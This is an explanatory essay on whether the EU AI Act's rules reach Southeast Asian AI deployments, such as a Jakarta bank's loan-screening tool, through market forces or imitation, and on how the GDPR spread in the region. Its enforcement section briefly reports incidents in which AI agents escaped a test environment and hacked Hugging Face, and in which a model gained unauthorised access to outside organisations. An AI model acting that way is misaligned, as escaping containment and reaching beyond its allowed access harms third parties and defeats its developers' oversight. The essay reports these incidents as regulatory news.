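# The Brussels Effect and Whether EU AI Rules Reach Southeast Asia

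## The EU AI Act and AI use in Southeast Asia

The Brussels effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU through market forces and imitation, without treaty or coercion. In its de facto form, companies follow EU rules for what they sell outside the EU, though no law there requires it. In its de jure form, governments outside the EU write similar rules into their own law. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. A newer candidate is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, a general law on artificial intelligence that sets duties by level of risk. It entered into force in August 2024.

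Southeast Asia is a good place to look for a Brussels Effect because the EU cannot legislate there, and companies and public bodies in the region buy much of their AI from abroad. The question is whether any EU rule shapes the AI that a bank in Jakarta uses to help decide who gets a loan, or that a hospital in Manila uses to help decide which patient a doctor sees first.

### A loan tool in Jakarta

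Suppose the Jakarta bank wants software to screen personal loan applications. In an ordinary arrangement, it would buy a tool from an integrator in Singapore, a firm that assembles AI products for business customers. The integrator would rent a large model from a US company, or download one that a Chinese company has released openly, rather than train its own. It would then add the bank's lending criteria, a connection to the bank's records, and a screen where a loan officer reads the result.

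A deployment like this has three layers, and a different company controls each. The base model provides a general ability to read and reason. The application turns that ability into a loan-screening product. The organisation using the product, here the bank, decides which applicants it screens and what happens to them afterwards.

The AI Act divides things up in much the same way. The definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3* (an online copy of that part of the Act), include these:

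- A *general-purpose AI model* is a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. Large language models are the standard case.
- A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, paid or free.
- A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

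According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. So the US or Chinese company is the provider of a model, the integrator is the provider of a system, and the bank is a deployer. The Act also uses the term "downstream provider" for a firm that builds a model into a system.

The EU AI Act defines placing an AI system on the market as making it available on the Union market. An integrator that sells a system only to an Indonesian bank therefore ordinarily has no obligations under the Act, though it could if the bank were in Frankfurt. There are exceptions, such as when someone in the EU uses the system's output, but they do not cover a Jakarta bank lending to people in Jakarta.

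### What the Act requires

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. Most systems fall into the lowest level, where the Act imposes no duties. According to the European Commission, 85% of AI systems were expected to fall into this level when it drafted the law.

The Act bans AI practices at its highest level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A bank in Frankfurt that used software to read the moods of its call-centre staff would be breaking the law, unless it did so for medical or safety reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lawyers call the AI Omnibus, added the ninth ban when it amended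 the AI Act in July 2026. This ban covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies to "nudifier" apps, and also to general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using them and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place, such as refusal training or output filters.

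The Act places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used in one of eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education, policing and border control, or because it is, or is part of, a product that already needs safety approval under EU law, such as a medical device. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the sensitive uses, including AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score, except to detect fraud. The Jakarta tool fits that description if the applicants are people and not companies. The law firm William Fry reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat a credit-scoring system as high-risk whatever else it does, so adding other functions to the tool would not change this.

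One organisation can have AI tools at several risk levels, as the Manila hospital shows. Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk because it is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. AI that is a safety component of a medical device is high-risk under the rules for regulated products. A chatbot that books appointments is not high-risk, but patients must know that it is a machine. The Act imposes no duties for a spam filter.

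For high-risk systems, the provider has most of the obligations. It must run a risk-management system, control the quality of its data, and design the product to record logs and allow human oversight. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 16* adds a quality-management system, a conformity assessment before sale, and the CE mark, the label a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets EU requirements. The deployer has fewer obligations, which the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell people when a high-risk system is used in making decisions about them.

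For the loan tool in Frankfurt, the integrator would have to document and assess the product before selling it, a trained loan officer would have to be able to overrule it, and the applicant would learn that AI was involved. The applicant in Jakarta gets none of these protections from EU law. If that applicant has them anyway, the reason could as easily be Indonesian law or the bank's own caution as indirect European influence.

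Transparency duties apply to particular kinds of system at any level of risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, providers of chatbots must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that machines can detect. That mark is not enough for deepfakes, which deployers must label in a way that people can see or hear without special tools, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The loan tool would barely be affected by this part of the Act, since only the bank's own staff deal with it. If the bank gave its borrowers a chatbot, the chatbot duty would apply.

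General-purpose models have duties of their own, whatever anyone later builds on them. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, for the authorities to request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
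- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice that the EU published in 2025. The European Commission's AI Office enforces this part of the law.

If the Singapore integrator fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data), it does not automatically take on the duties of a model provider, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The first two duties on the list do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence whose weights and architecture are public, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An integrator that builds on a rented US model can therefore expect documentation that EU law requires its supplier to write, while one that downloads an open Chinese model may have no such document to ask for.

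In the loan tool's supply chain, the developers of the base model are the most likely to sell in Europe, and their duties under the Act are mostly paperwork. The duties that would change a borrower's experience (oversight, logs, notice, a conformity assessment) fall on the integrator and the bank, which may have no European business. An EU rule can therefore easily reach the base model in a Southeast Asian deployment without changing what the integrator or the bank does.

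### The timetable

The Act's duties start on different dates, and the AI Omnibus changed several of those dates. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, except for the row on older models, which is from the Commission's FAQ.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
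| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the bans and of the model and transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material; marking of output by generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the listed sensitive uses, including credit scoring |
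| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July, after legislators split it off from a larger package and hurried it through, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU explained in the text of the Omnibus that it delayed the duties because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise those companies.

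As of December 2026, the high-risk rules do not yet bind anyone. The Act has not required any provider to put a credit-scoring tool through the conformity assessment, or any bank to tell an applicant about one. Because the rules have not yet affected products in Europe, nobody can observe their effect on products in Southeast Asia. Companies may be preparing early, but the EU has already postponed the rules once, so early preparation is weak evidence of how companies will behave when the rules bind. De jure spread can happen sooner, since a parliament can copy the text of a law long before the original applies.

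Besides the postponement, the Omnibus narrowed the Act somewhat. The definition of a safety component now excludes AI that only assists users or improves performance. The Omnibus also moved machinery from the full high-risk regime to the machinery law, and it lets the Commission waive particular duties where product law already gives equal protection. A Southeast Asian government that copied the 2024 text would now have a somewhat stricter law than the EU's.

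Older systems will delay any effect further. A high-risk system already on the EU market when the rules start can stay there without meeting them, so long as its design does not change significantly. The sources disagree about the cut-off. In its *EU AI Update*

The law firm Orrick (2026) puts the cut-off for exempting AI systems already on the EU market at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, while the European Commission's FAQ page still gives 2 August 2026. The Commission's date is probably a leftover, since the high-risk rules were due to start then before the Omnibus delayed them. On Orrick's reading, a credit-scoring tool that reaches the EU market in November 2027 could remain on sale for years without a conformity assessment.

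Only a fairly small set of the Act's rules can be studied for effects so far. The eight bans have applied for almost two years, the duties for general-purpose AI models for sixteen months (with enforcement for the last four), and the transparency duties for four months.

### ASEAN

Southeast Asia has no counterpart to the EU's lawmaking. Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 1967. Brunei, Vietnam, Laos, Myanmar and Cambodia joined between 1984 and 1999, and Timor-Leste became the eleventh member in October 2025. ASEAN has no parliament that can pass laws and no common regulator. Its members decide by consultation and consensus, so a single government can hold up a decision. They sign binding treaties, mainly on trade, but most of their technology agreements are declarations, frameworks and guides that companies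 and governments may follow or ignore.

An EU regulation directly binds companies in all 27 member states, but nothing ASEAN adopts on AI directly binds companies in Southeast Asia. EU-style duties can therefore become binding there only one country at a time, and the countries differ enormously in wealth, administrative capacity and political system. In June 2026 the journalist Vicky Feliren advised technology managers in the region to learn which AI rules are voluntary and which are mandatory. *AI rules in South-east Asia* (Feliren, 2026) describes mandatory rules that include existing data protection laws, new AI regulations and the rules of particular industries. Banks are subject to industry rules almost everywhere, so a bank in Jakarta answers to Indonesian authorities regardless of what the EU does.

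### How an EU rule could reach the loan tool

There are six ways in which an EU rule could still affect the tool:

- **Direct application.** The AI Act binds the integrator or the bank by its own terms, because of some link to the EU. This is extraterritorial application, which is distinct from the Brussels effect.
- **Contracts.** A European customer, investor or parent company makes compliance with EU rules a condition of doing business.
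- **One product for all markets.** The developer of the base model meets the EU's rules once and sells the same version in Jakarta.
- **Regional guidance.** ASEAN recommends practices that resemble the Act's, and the integrator or the bank adopts them.
- **National law.** Indonesia writes EU-style duties into its own law. (Vietnam already has a general AI law.)
- **Trade agreements.** Indonesia accepts commitments on digital rules in return for access to a market, which would be a matter of treaty and so also outside the Brussels effect proper.

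## The Brussels effect: its conditions and whether AI meets them

Suppose an auditor finds that the Singapore integrator keeps a thick file on how it tested the loan tool, much like the file the AI Act will require. The auditor could not tell from the file alone why the integrator keeps it. The integrator may also sell the tool in Frankfurt, or it may have decided that keeping records one way is simpler for all its customers, including those in Jakarta. Indonesia may have copied the EU's law, or the integrator may follow an international standard that European officials helped to write.

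The legal scholar Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, sorts these explanations into four "Brussels effects":

- **Extraterritorial application.** EU law itself imposes duties on companies outside the EU, for acts that have effects inside it.
- **Legislative emulation.** This is the de jure effect. Greenleaf's example for the AI Act is Chile.
- **De facto corporate adoption.** This is the de facto effect, and the integrator's single file for all its customers would be a case of it.
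- **Adoption in international agreements and standards.** EU ideas enter a treaty or a technical standard, and countries then write that treaty or standard into their own rules.

It is better to exclude extraterritorial application from the term "Brussels effect", because a company in that case is obeying a law that binds it. Contracts don't fit Greenleaf's list well. If a German parent company requires its Jakarta subsidiary to use only AI that meets the EU AI Act, the parent made that choice, not a legislature or the market.

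The forms of spread would respond differently if the EU repealed the Act tomorrow. An integrator that kept the file only for its Frankfurt customers could stop at once. One that had standardised on a single file would have less reason to continue, and would probably let it lapse over a few years. An Indonesian law, an example of de jure spread, would stay in force until Indonesia changed it.

### Bradford's argument

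The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the phrase "Brussels effect" to explain why companies often follow EU rules in countries that ask for less. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, lists the five conditions in Bradford's theory:

1. The EU market is large enough that companies want to be in it.
2. The EU has the regulatory capacity to design rules and impose them.
3. The rules are stringent, so that a product that meets them will probably meet other countries' rules too.
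4. The target of the rules is inelastic, which roughly means that regulation does not drive the business away.
5. The product is non-divisible: making separate versions for separate markets is impossible, or costs more than one version for all.

The first, second and fourth conditions lead a company to make a compliant product for Europe. Stringency makes that product legal nearly everywhere else, and non-divisibility prevents the company from selling a cheaper one there. The de jure effect can then follow, because companies that already comply everywhere have a reason to lobby other governments for rules like the EU's and against rules that conflict with them.

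Market size is the easiest condition to check. The EU has about 450 million consumers, according to Engler's 2022 Brookings forecast, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. The large developers want those consumers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, X signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

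But the condition applies to each company separately. Most developers of base models meet it, while the integrator and the bank usually do not, and even a much larger EU market would not change that.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Regulatory capacity matters because a developer that ignores the Act in Frankfurt has no compliant version to sell in Jakarta. On paper, the EU's powers over general-purpose models are strong. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to the same ceiling as for the transparency duties. It can also shut a company out of the EU market. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page describes the procedural rules,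 in force since 10 August, on how providers must open a model to testing, how the Commission picks independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings.

The AI Office has a small staff for these powers. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 145 people in six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) cites a parliamentary reply in which Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, gave a figure of just over 40. The Commission wants 38 more people. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) described that expansion as already under way, but Soares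 reports that it still depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the office's compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff. They have about 72. Transformer also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which cannot fine anyone, started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office.

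Seventy-two people may still be enough to oversee the most capable models, since only a few companies make them. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on them. There will be far more high-risk systems, such as credit-scoring tools, and national authorities will do most of the enforcing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) acknowledges that this depends on member states designating those authorities and funding them properly.

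The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the approach before August as very cooperative. In its requests, the Office assumed that providers had used the grace period to prepare their documents and appoint an EU representative. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

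The hardest case came from two incidents that summer. AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A model at Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarised in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 9 October the Commission also convened its panel of independent experts to discuss loss of control (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

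*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission as answering that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

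Lawyers also doubt that the Act covers the two incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess risk.

After four months, the AI Office had used the mildest of its powers against the two companies. That's not a bad record for a new regulator, and proceedings against well-funded companies take a long time anywhere. But four months is too short for developers to learn what consequences they would face for ignoring the Act. The EU's influence over the most advanced systems is also limited. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports a long wait for a model that had alarmed European cybersecurity officials.

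### Strictness and escape

Compared with a country that has no AI law, the EU's duties for model providers are stringent simply because they are binding. But the high-risk duties do not apply yet, so for now the gap in stringency is smaller than the text of the EU law suggests.

Almada and Radu (2024) point out in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that other countries can legislate directly on fundamental rights, while the EU wrote the AI Act mainly as a product-safety law. A product that meets the Act might therefore still break a stricter rights law elsewhere, and its developer would then lose one of its reasons for selling the EU version everywhere.

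Almada takes inelasticity to mean that regulation doesn't change demand for the product much, while Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes it as companies' limited ability to move their business out of the regulator's reach.

On Crum's reading, AI meets the condition in part. The Act's duties apply to selling in the EU, so a developer can't escape them by moving its headquarters from Paris to Singapore. It can still delay a European release or leave out a feature there. Work done before a sale is much easier to keep away from European regulators, as the dispute over the OpenAI and Anthropic tests shows. How far Almada's reading holds will depend on the product. A bank that has rebuilt its loan process around a model won't drop it over a labelling rule, but someone who makes pictures for fun may switch image generators to avoid a visible mark.

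A stricter rule leaves more room for an effect abroad, but it is also more expensive for companies to follow outside the EU. Whether a company does so depends on how much a second version of its product would cost.

### One version or two

Take a developer that already sells a compliant version in the EU. It now has to decide what to sell in the rest of the world. If it sells the EU version there too, it pays an extra compliance cost, *M*, and loses some revenue, *L*, from customers who would have preferred the other version. It also gains *B*, the extra business from customers abroad who value EU-grade compliance. If it makes a second version instead, it pays *S* to build and maintain it. One version is the better choice when *B* − *M* − *L* is greater than −*S*, that is, when

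*S* + *B* > *M* + *L*.

The cost of complying inside the EU doesn't appear, because the developer pays it either way. Non-divisibility in Bradford's sense is the case where *S* is very large.

The figures below are invented, in millions of euros a year, for a company that sells a model and some applications built on it.

| What EU law requires | *S* | *B* | *M* | *L* | *S* + *B* | *M* + *L* | Cheaper choice |
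|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of the model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.15 | One version |
| Machine-readable watermark on output | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | One version, narrowly |
| No emotion recognition in workplaces | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 0.4 | 5 | Two versions |

Once the company has written its documentation, it can send it to a customer in Singapore at almost no cost, and a bank there may well ask for it. Not having to write a second set saves the company little, but reusing the first has almost no disadvantage.

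The watermark is a close call, and small changes in the market could change the decision in either direction. A second version is expensive because the company would have to run and test two ways of producing output. But the mark also has running costs, and some users abroad will dislike it. If rivals without watermarks started to win those users and *L* rose from 1 to 2, *M* + *L* would be 3, and the company would switch the mark off outside Europe.

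Emotion recognition is the clearest case against the de facto effect. Leaving the feature out costs nothing, so *M* is zero, but *L* includes every euro that employers outside the EU would have paid for it. Hiding the feature from EU customers with a software switch is cheap. Because a ban removes all of a feature's value, bans should be less likely to spread beyond the EU than duties to document or label, except where the feature earns little or embarrasses the company everywhere.

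*S* depends a lot on how early in development the regional difference is introduced. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) uses the term "early forking" for a change to something fundamental early in development, which forces a company to maintain two separate sets of technology. Retraining a large model to suit one region would be an early fork. Adding a notice to a chatbot or turning off a button happens at the end of development and costs little. *S* also falls with practice, because a company that already checks where its users are can add the next regional difference for much less than the first.

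Enforcement also affects *S*. A second, non-compliant version can leak into the EU, for example through a customer in Jakarta that also serves people in Germany. The expected fine for such leaks is part of the cost of keeping two versions, so *S* shrinks if developers think the AI Office will never catch them.

Southeast Asian customers have less influence on this than the formula might suggest. *B* and *L* are totals for all markets outside the EU, and for a US developer the largest of those is usually the United States. If the developer makes two versions, customers in Jakarta will probably get the one made for Americans, and if it makes only one, that may be because US customers didn't mind the EU's rule.

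Companies cannot easily limit some of the Act's duties to Europe. Those that develop the most capable models must assess risks and keep the models secure, which includes containing agents during testing. If the AI Office got OpenAI to change how it isolates a model during testing, the change would protect a bank in Jakarta as much as one in Frankfurt. But nobody in Jakarta would see the change, and lawyers dispute the legal reach of this part of the Act more than any other.

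### What forecasters expected

Siegmann and Anderljung made the most confident forecast, though they called it tentative. Writing in August 2022 about the Commission's draft, they expected both forms of the effect for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto form because of the EU market's size, its many multinational firms, the EU's skill as a regulator, fairly inelastic demand for some products, and the cost of building separate versions from early in development. They thought duties on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity were more likely to spread than most others. Among products, they thought medical devices, some worker-management systems and certain legal software were especially likely to follow EU rules abroad. They ranked credit-scoring systems near the bottom because their markets tend to be regional. By this forecast, the Manila hospital's medical devices are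 much more likely to follow EU rules than the Jakarta loan tool.

They gave different reasons for the de jure form. Governments might adopt similar laws because they think the EU's rules are good, encounter them in international negotiations, or want better trade with the EU. Local companies might also already comply, which would make a similar law easier to pass.

Engler's 2022 forecast for Brookings was narrower. Because every variation in a factory's process costs money, Engler expected foreign manufacturers of AI-equipped machines to adopt the EU's process for everyone. Engler also expected a strong effect on LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from one worldwide network that can't be divided by country. A contractor that builds a separate résumé-screening model for each employer would probably follow the Act only in Europe. It might keep logs elsewhere too, since logging is easy to reuse,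 but it would skip expensive work there, such as human oversight and quality management. Engler thought chatbot notices would become universal on websites but less so in phone apps, which companies often make country by country.

Although their conclusions differ, both forecasts rank AI in regulated products among the most likely to show a Brussels effect and localised services among the least likely. They disagree about how hard it is to make separate versions of software for different markets. Siegmann and Anderljung had in mind decisions that a developer makes early and cannot easily undo, while Engler had in mind code that a contractor rewrites for each client anyway. Both are right about the products they describe, and the loan tool looks more like the kind Engler had in mind.

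Because the high-risk rules are delayed, nobody can yet judge either forecast on its main subject, but a few of the reasons behind the forecasts have been tested. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that lawmakers might add rules for general-purpose models, which they later did. Their view of the EU as a highly capable regulator looks too generous so far, because the technical standards and the national authorities were both late. Engler warned that much of the Act would depend on standards bodies, where foreign companies and governments also have influence. The late standards support the point about dependence but don't show who influenced their content.

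Almada and Radu argued that the Act could spread and still disappoint the countries that copy it. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act on its power over the single market and borrowed its method from product safety. That method treats a risk as the probability of a harm times its severity. It works for a machine that might crush a hand, but less well for a loan model that turns down slightly too many applicants from one district, because that harm may look trivial in each case and serious only when added up. Providers also have to turn abstract legal requirements into software themselves, with help from private standards bodies in which the public has little voice.

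This argument has held up fairly well as a reading of the law, and the AI Omnibus moved machinery further into ordinary product law. It is less reliable as a forecast, because a country can copy the Act without its weaknesses. Almada, for example, describes a Brazilian bill that takes the EU's framework and tries to strengthen its protection of rights. A product-safety law might also be much better than nothing for a country with no AI law.

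Crum doubted that the EU sets the standard at all and saw the AI Act as one experiment among several. In Crum's view, governments face the same technology, none of them knows which rules work, and each watches the others and copies selectively. Crum also argued that AI differs from the online services that the GDPR governed. Its risks are more uncertain, a few large companies may not end up dominating the market, and companies don't see regulation only as a burden because they need some of it to win customers' trust. Crum also found the Act too procedural and open-ended to work as a finished template.

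Later events support Crum's picture best. The EU rewrote part of its own law before the main duties applied. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the New York Times found the Act, once a model for others, had become a "cautionary tale". Commission officials are also seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, over US resistance. They would have less need for one if companies and governments were adopting the EU's rules unprompted. This evidence is limited because the proposed agreement is mainly about dangerous frontier systems and has little to do with credit scoring or hiring. So far there is less evidence for the other half of Crum's prediction, that the EU would borrow from other countries as much as they borrow from it.

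In March 2025, Almada came to a similar view and explained why copying might fail. Many governments lack the technical and legal staff to run such a law. Some want to write their own rules as a matter of sovereignty. Companies that might have lobbied for EU-style rules may also lobby against them. Almada noted that South Korea's new law and Japan's bill had put innovation first and avoided the stricter EU requirements.

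### What a uniform product leaves behind

When a company sells the EU version of its product abroad, only part of the protection goes with it, though most accounts of the de facto effect assume that all of it does. Safeguards built into the product go with it, but much of the AI Act consists of duties on people and powers for officials, which are not part of the product.

If the formula favours one version in every respect and the integrator sells the Frankfurt version of the loan tool unchanged in Jakarta, the Jakarta borrower benefits from whatever testing the integrator did and from any improvement in the training data. The tool records its decisions, and the loan officer's screen has a button to overrule it.

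The button does little unless somebody uses it. The Act's duties on oversight, logs and notice will bind the bank in Frankfurt but not the bank in Jakarta, which has the same software. The Jakarta bank can tell its staff to accept every recommendation and delete the logs each week, and its product will still be identical to the one in Frankfurt.

Other protections are not built into the software. Providers will have to register a credit-scoring tool in an EU database before selling it in the EU. A bank in Frankfurt will have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to a supervisor. According to Uuk, this assessment becomes compulsory in December 2027, and the Commission is now consulting on a template for it. Selling the same tool in Jakarta triggers neither requirement.

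The European Commission has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel through which firms that build on a model can report its provider. The Singapore integrator might have something useful to report. If its US supplier had never written the documentation that EU law requires, the supplier would be breaking the Act no matter who reported it. The borrower in Jakarta is in a weaker position. The AI Office cannot act on a complaint that an Indonesian bank ignored its own loan officer, because no one involved has broken EU law.

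Built-in features can still make local rules cheaper to follow. If Indonesian authorities required the bank to keep its logs and give a trained officer the final say, the bank could comply within weeks, because the integrator had already built the logging and the override button for Europe. The borrower's right to the officer's review would come from Indonesian law.

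## What the GDPR changed in Southeast Asia

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 lets people object to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. The GDPR contains much the same rule. If a bank in Jakarta let software reject loan applicants with nobody checking, an applicant could object. The right probably no longer applies once a loan officer signs off each result, even if the officer never disagrees with the software.

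The evidence that governments copied the GDPR is good for some Southeast Asian countries and poor for others. The evidence for a de facto effect is mixed and comes mostly from American websites.

### Laws older than the GDPR

Three of the region's general data protection laws predate the GDPR. Malaysia passed its Personal Data Protection Act in 2010 and brought it into effect in 2013. Singapore and the Philippines passed theirs in 2012. Le, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Global norms and regional innovation*, explain these laws mainly by domestic aims, such as winning the trust of foreign investors and online shoppers. The drafters worked within the common-law tradition and drew on recommendations from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and from APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum.

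European law had some influence in the region before the GDPR, through the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. The Philippine act's list of lawful reasons for processing data closely follows the directive's, and Malaysia's act resembles the British statute that put the directive into effect. European legal ideas can spread through such borrowing, but it took more than a decade and had little to do with access to European customers.

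Similarity to the GDPR is therefore poor evidence that a law copied it. The Philippine act of 2012 already let people see, correct and erase their data and required organisations to report some data breaches. The act matches the GDPR on many points, but the GDPR caused none of these similarities.

Amendments are better evidence of the GDPR's influence. In 2020 and 2021 Singapore introduced mandatory breach notices, a right to move one's data to another service, and a maximum fine of S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover. Malaysia's 2024 amendment also added breach notices and a right to move data. Le and colleagues interpret such reforms as catching up with a standard that the GDPR had raised. That is plausible for the right to move data, which few laws contained before the GDPR, but less clear for breach notices, which California had required since 2003.

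Malaysia's amendment also removed the feature of its old law that most resembled the EU's system, the minister's power to publish a list of approved countries to which companies could send personal data. Each company must now assess the destination itself and review that assessment at least every three years. The Philippine privacy regulator has proposed amendments that would strengthen its powers, but they were still under study as of 2025.

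### Laws written after it

Le and colleagues report that Thailand and Indonesia both acknowledged the GDPR's influence in their legislative materials. Thailand adopted its Personal Data Protection Act in 2019 and, after delays, brought it fully into effect in 2022. People there have called it "Thailand's GDPR". Like the GDPR, it covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the country or monitor their behaviour there.

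Indonesia's 2022 data protection law adopted almost all of the GDPR's principles, from the definition of personal data to the rules on sending it abroad. It also applies to conduct outside Indonesia that has legal consequences in the country.

Vietnam took a different route, starting with a Cybersecurity Law in 2018 that treated data mainly as a matter of national security and required companies to keep much of it in the country. A government decree in 2023 introduced consent rules, individual rights and breach notices, and a full Personal Data Protection Law followed in 2025. The 2025 law also contains provisions on AI, which the EU regulates in a separate act. Brunei adopted a Personal Data Protection Order for private organisations in 2025.

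The table covers the six countries that Le and colleagues compare.

| Country | General law | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 2010, amended 2024 | 1 million ringgit |
| Philippines | 2012 | 5 million pesos |
| Singapore | 2012, amended 2020–21 | S$1 million or 10% of annual turnover |
| Thailand | 2019 | 5 million baht (about €132,000) |
| Indonesia | 2022 | 2% of annual revenue |
| Vietnam | Decree 2023, law 2025 | 5% of the previous year's revenue, for illegal transfers abroad |

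One of the GDPR's best-known features is that it ties fines to company size, with a maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Half of these countries adopted the same approach. Thailand did not, though it otherwise followed the GDPR closely, and its maximum fine is a trivial amount for a large bank.

### What governments left out

The GDPR requires every member state to have a data protection authority that takes no instructions from the government. The Philippines comes closest, since its data protection law describes the National Privacy Commission as an independent body. Elsewhere the regulator usually sits inside the government or answers to it. Malaysia's commissioner reports to a minister. Singapore's commission is part of the agency that also promotes the digital industry. Vietnam's regulator is the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

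Some governments also exempted themselves. Le and colleagues note that Malaysia's act does not apply to the federal and state governments. Singapore's act leaves out public agencies, and Brunei's order covers only private organisations. Indonesia's law binds public bodies, but a separate 2019 regulation requires government agencies and their partners to keep their systems and data inside the country, which gives the state more control over data.

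## When the AI Act itself binds a company in Southeast Asia

The AI Act applies to some companies outside the EU, just as the GDPR and the privacy laws of Thailand and Indonesia apply to some companies abroad. A company in Manila or Penang can have duties under the Act without an office, an employee or a bank account in Europe. Its compliance is then not evidence of a Brussels effect, because the Act legally binds it.

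### Who falls under Article 2

Article 2 of the Act lists the people and companies to which the Act applies. The Omnibus amended other parts of the article and left this list alone, as the side-by-side text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows. Three entries decide most cases:

- **Article 2(1)(a), the market.** The Act applies to a provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or puts a system into service in the EU, wherever the provider has its seat.
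- **Article 2(1)(b), the location.** It applies to any deployer based in the EU.
- **Article 2(1)(c), the output.** It applies to a provider or deployer based outside the EU when the system's output "is used in the Union".

The Act also applies to importers and distributors, manufacturers that sell an AI system with their product under their own name, the EU representatives of foreign providers, and affected people in the EU.

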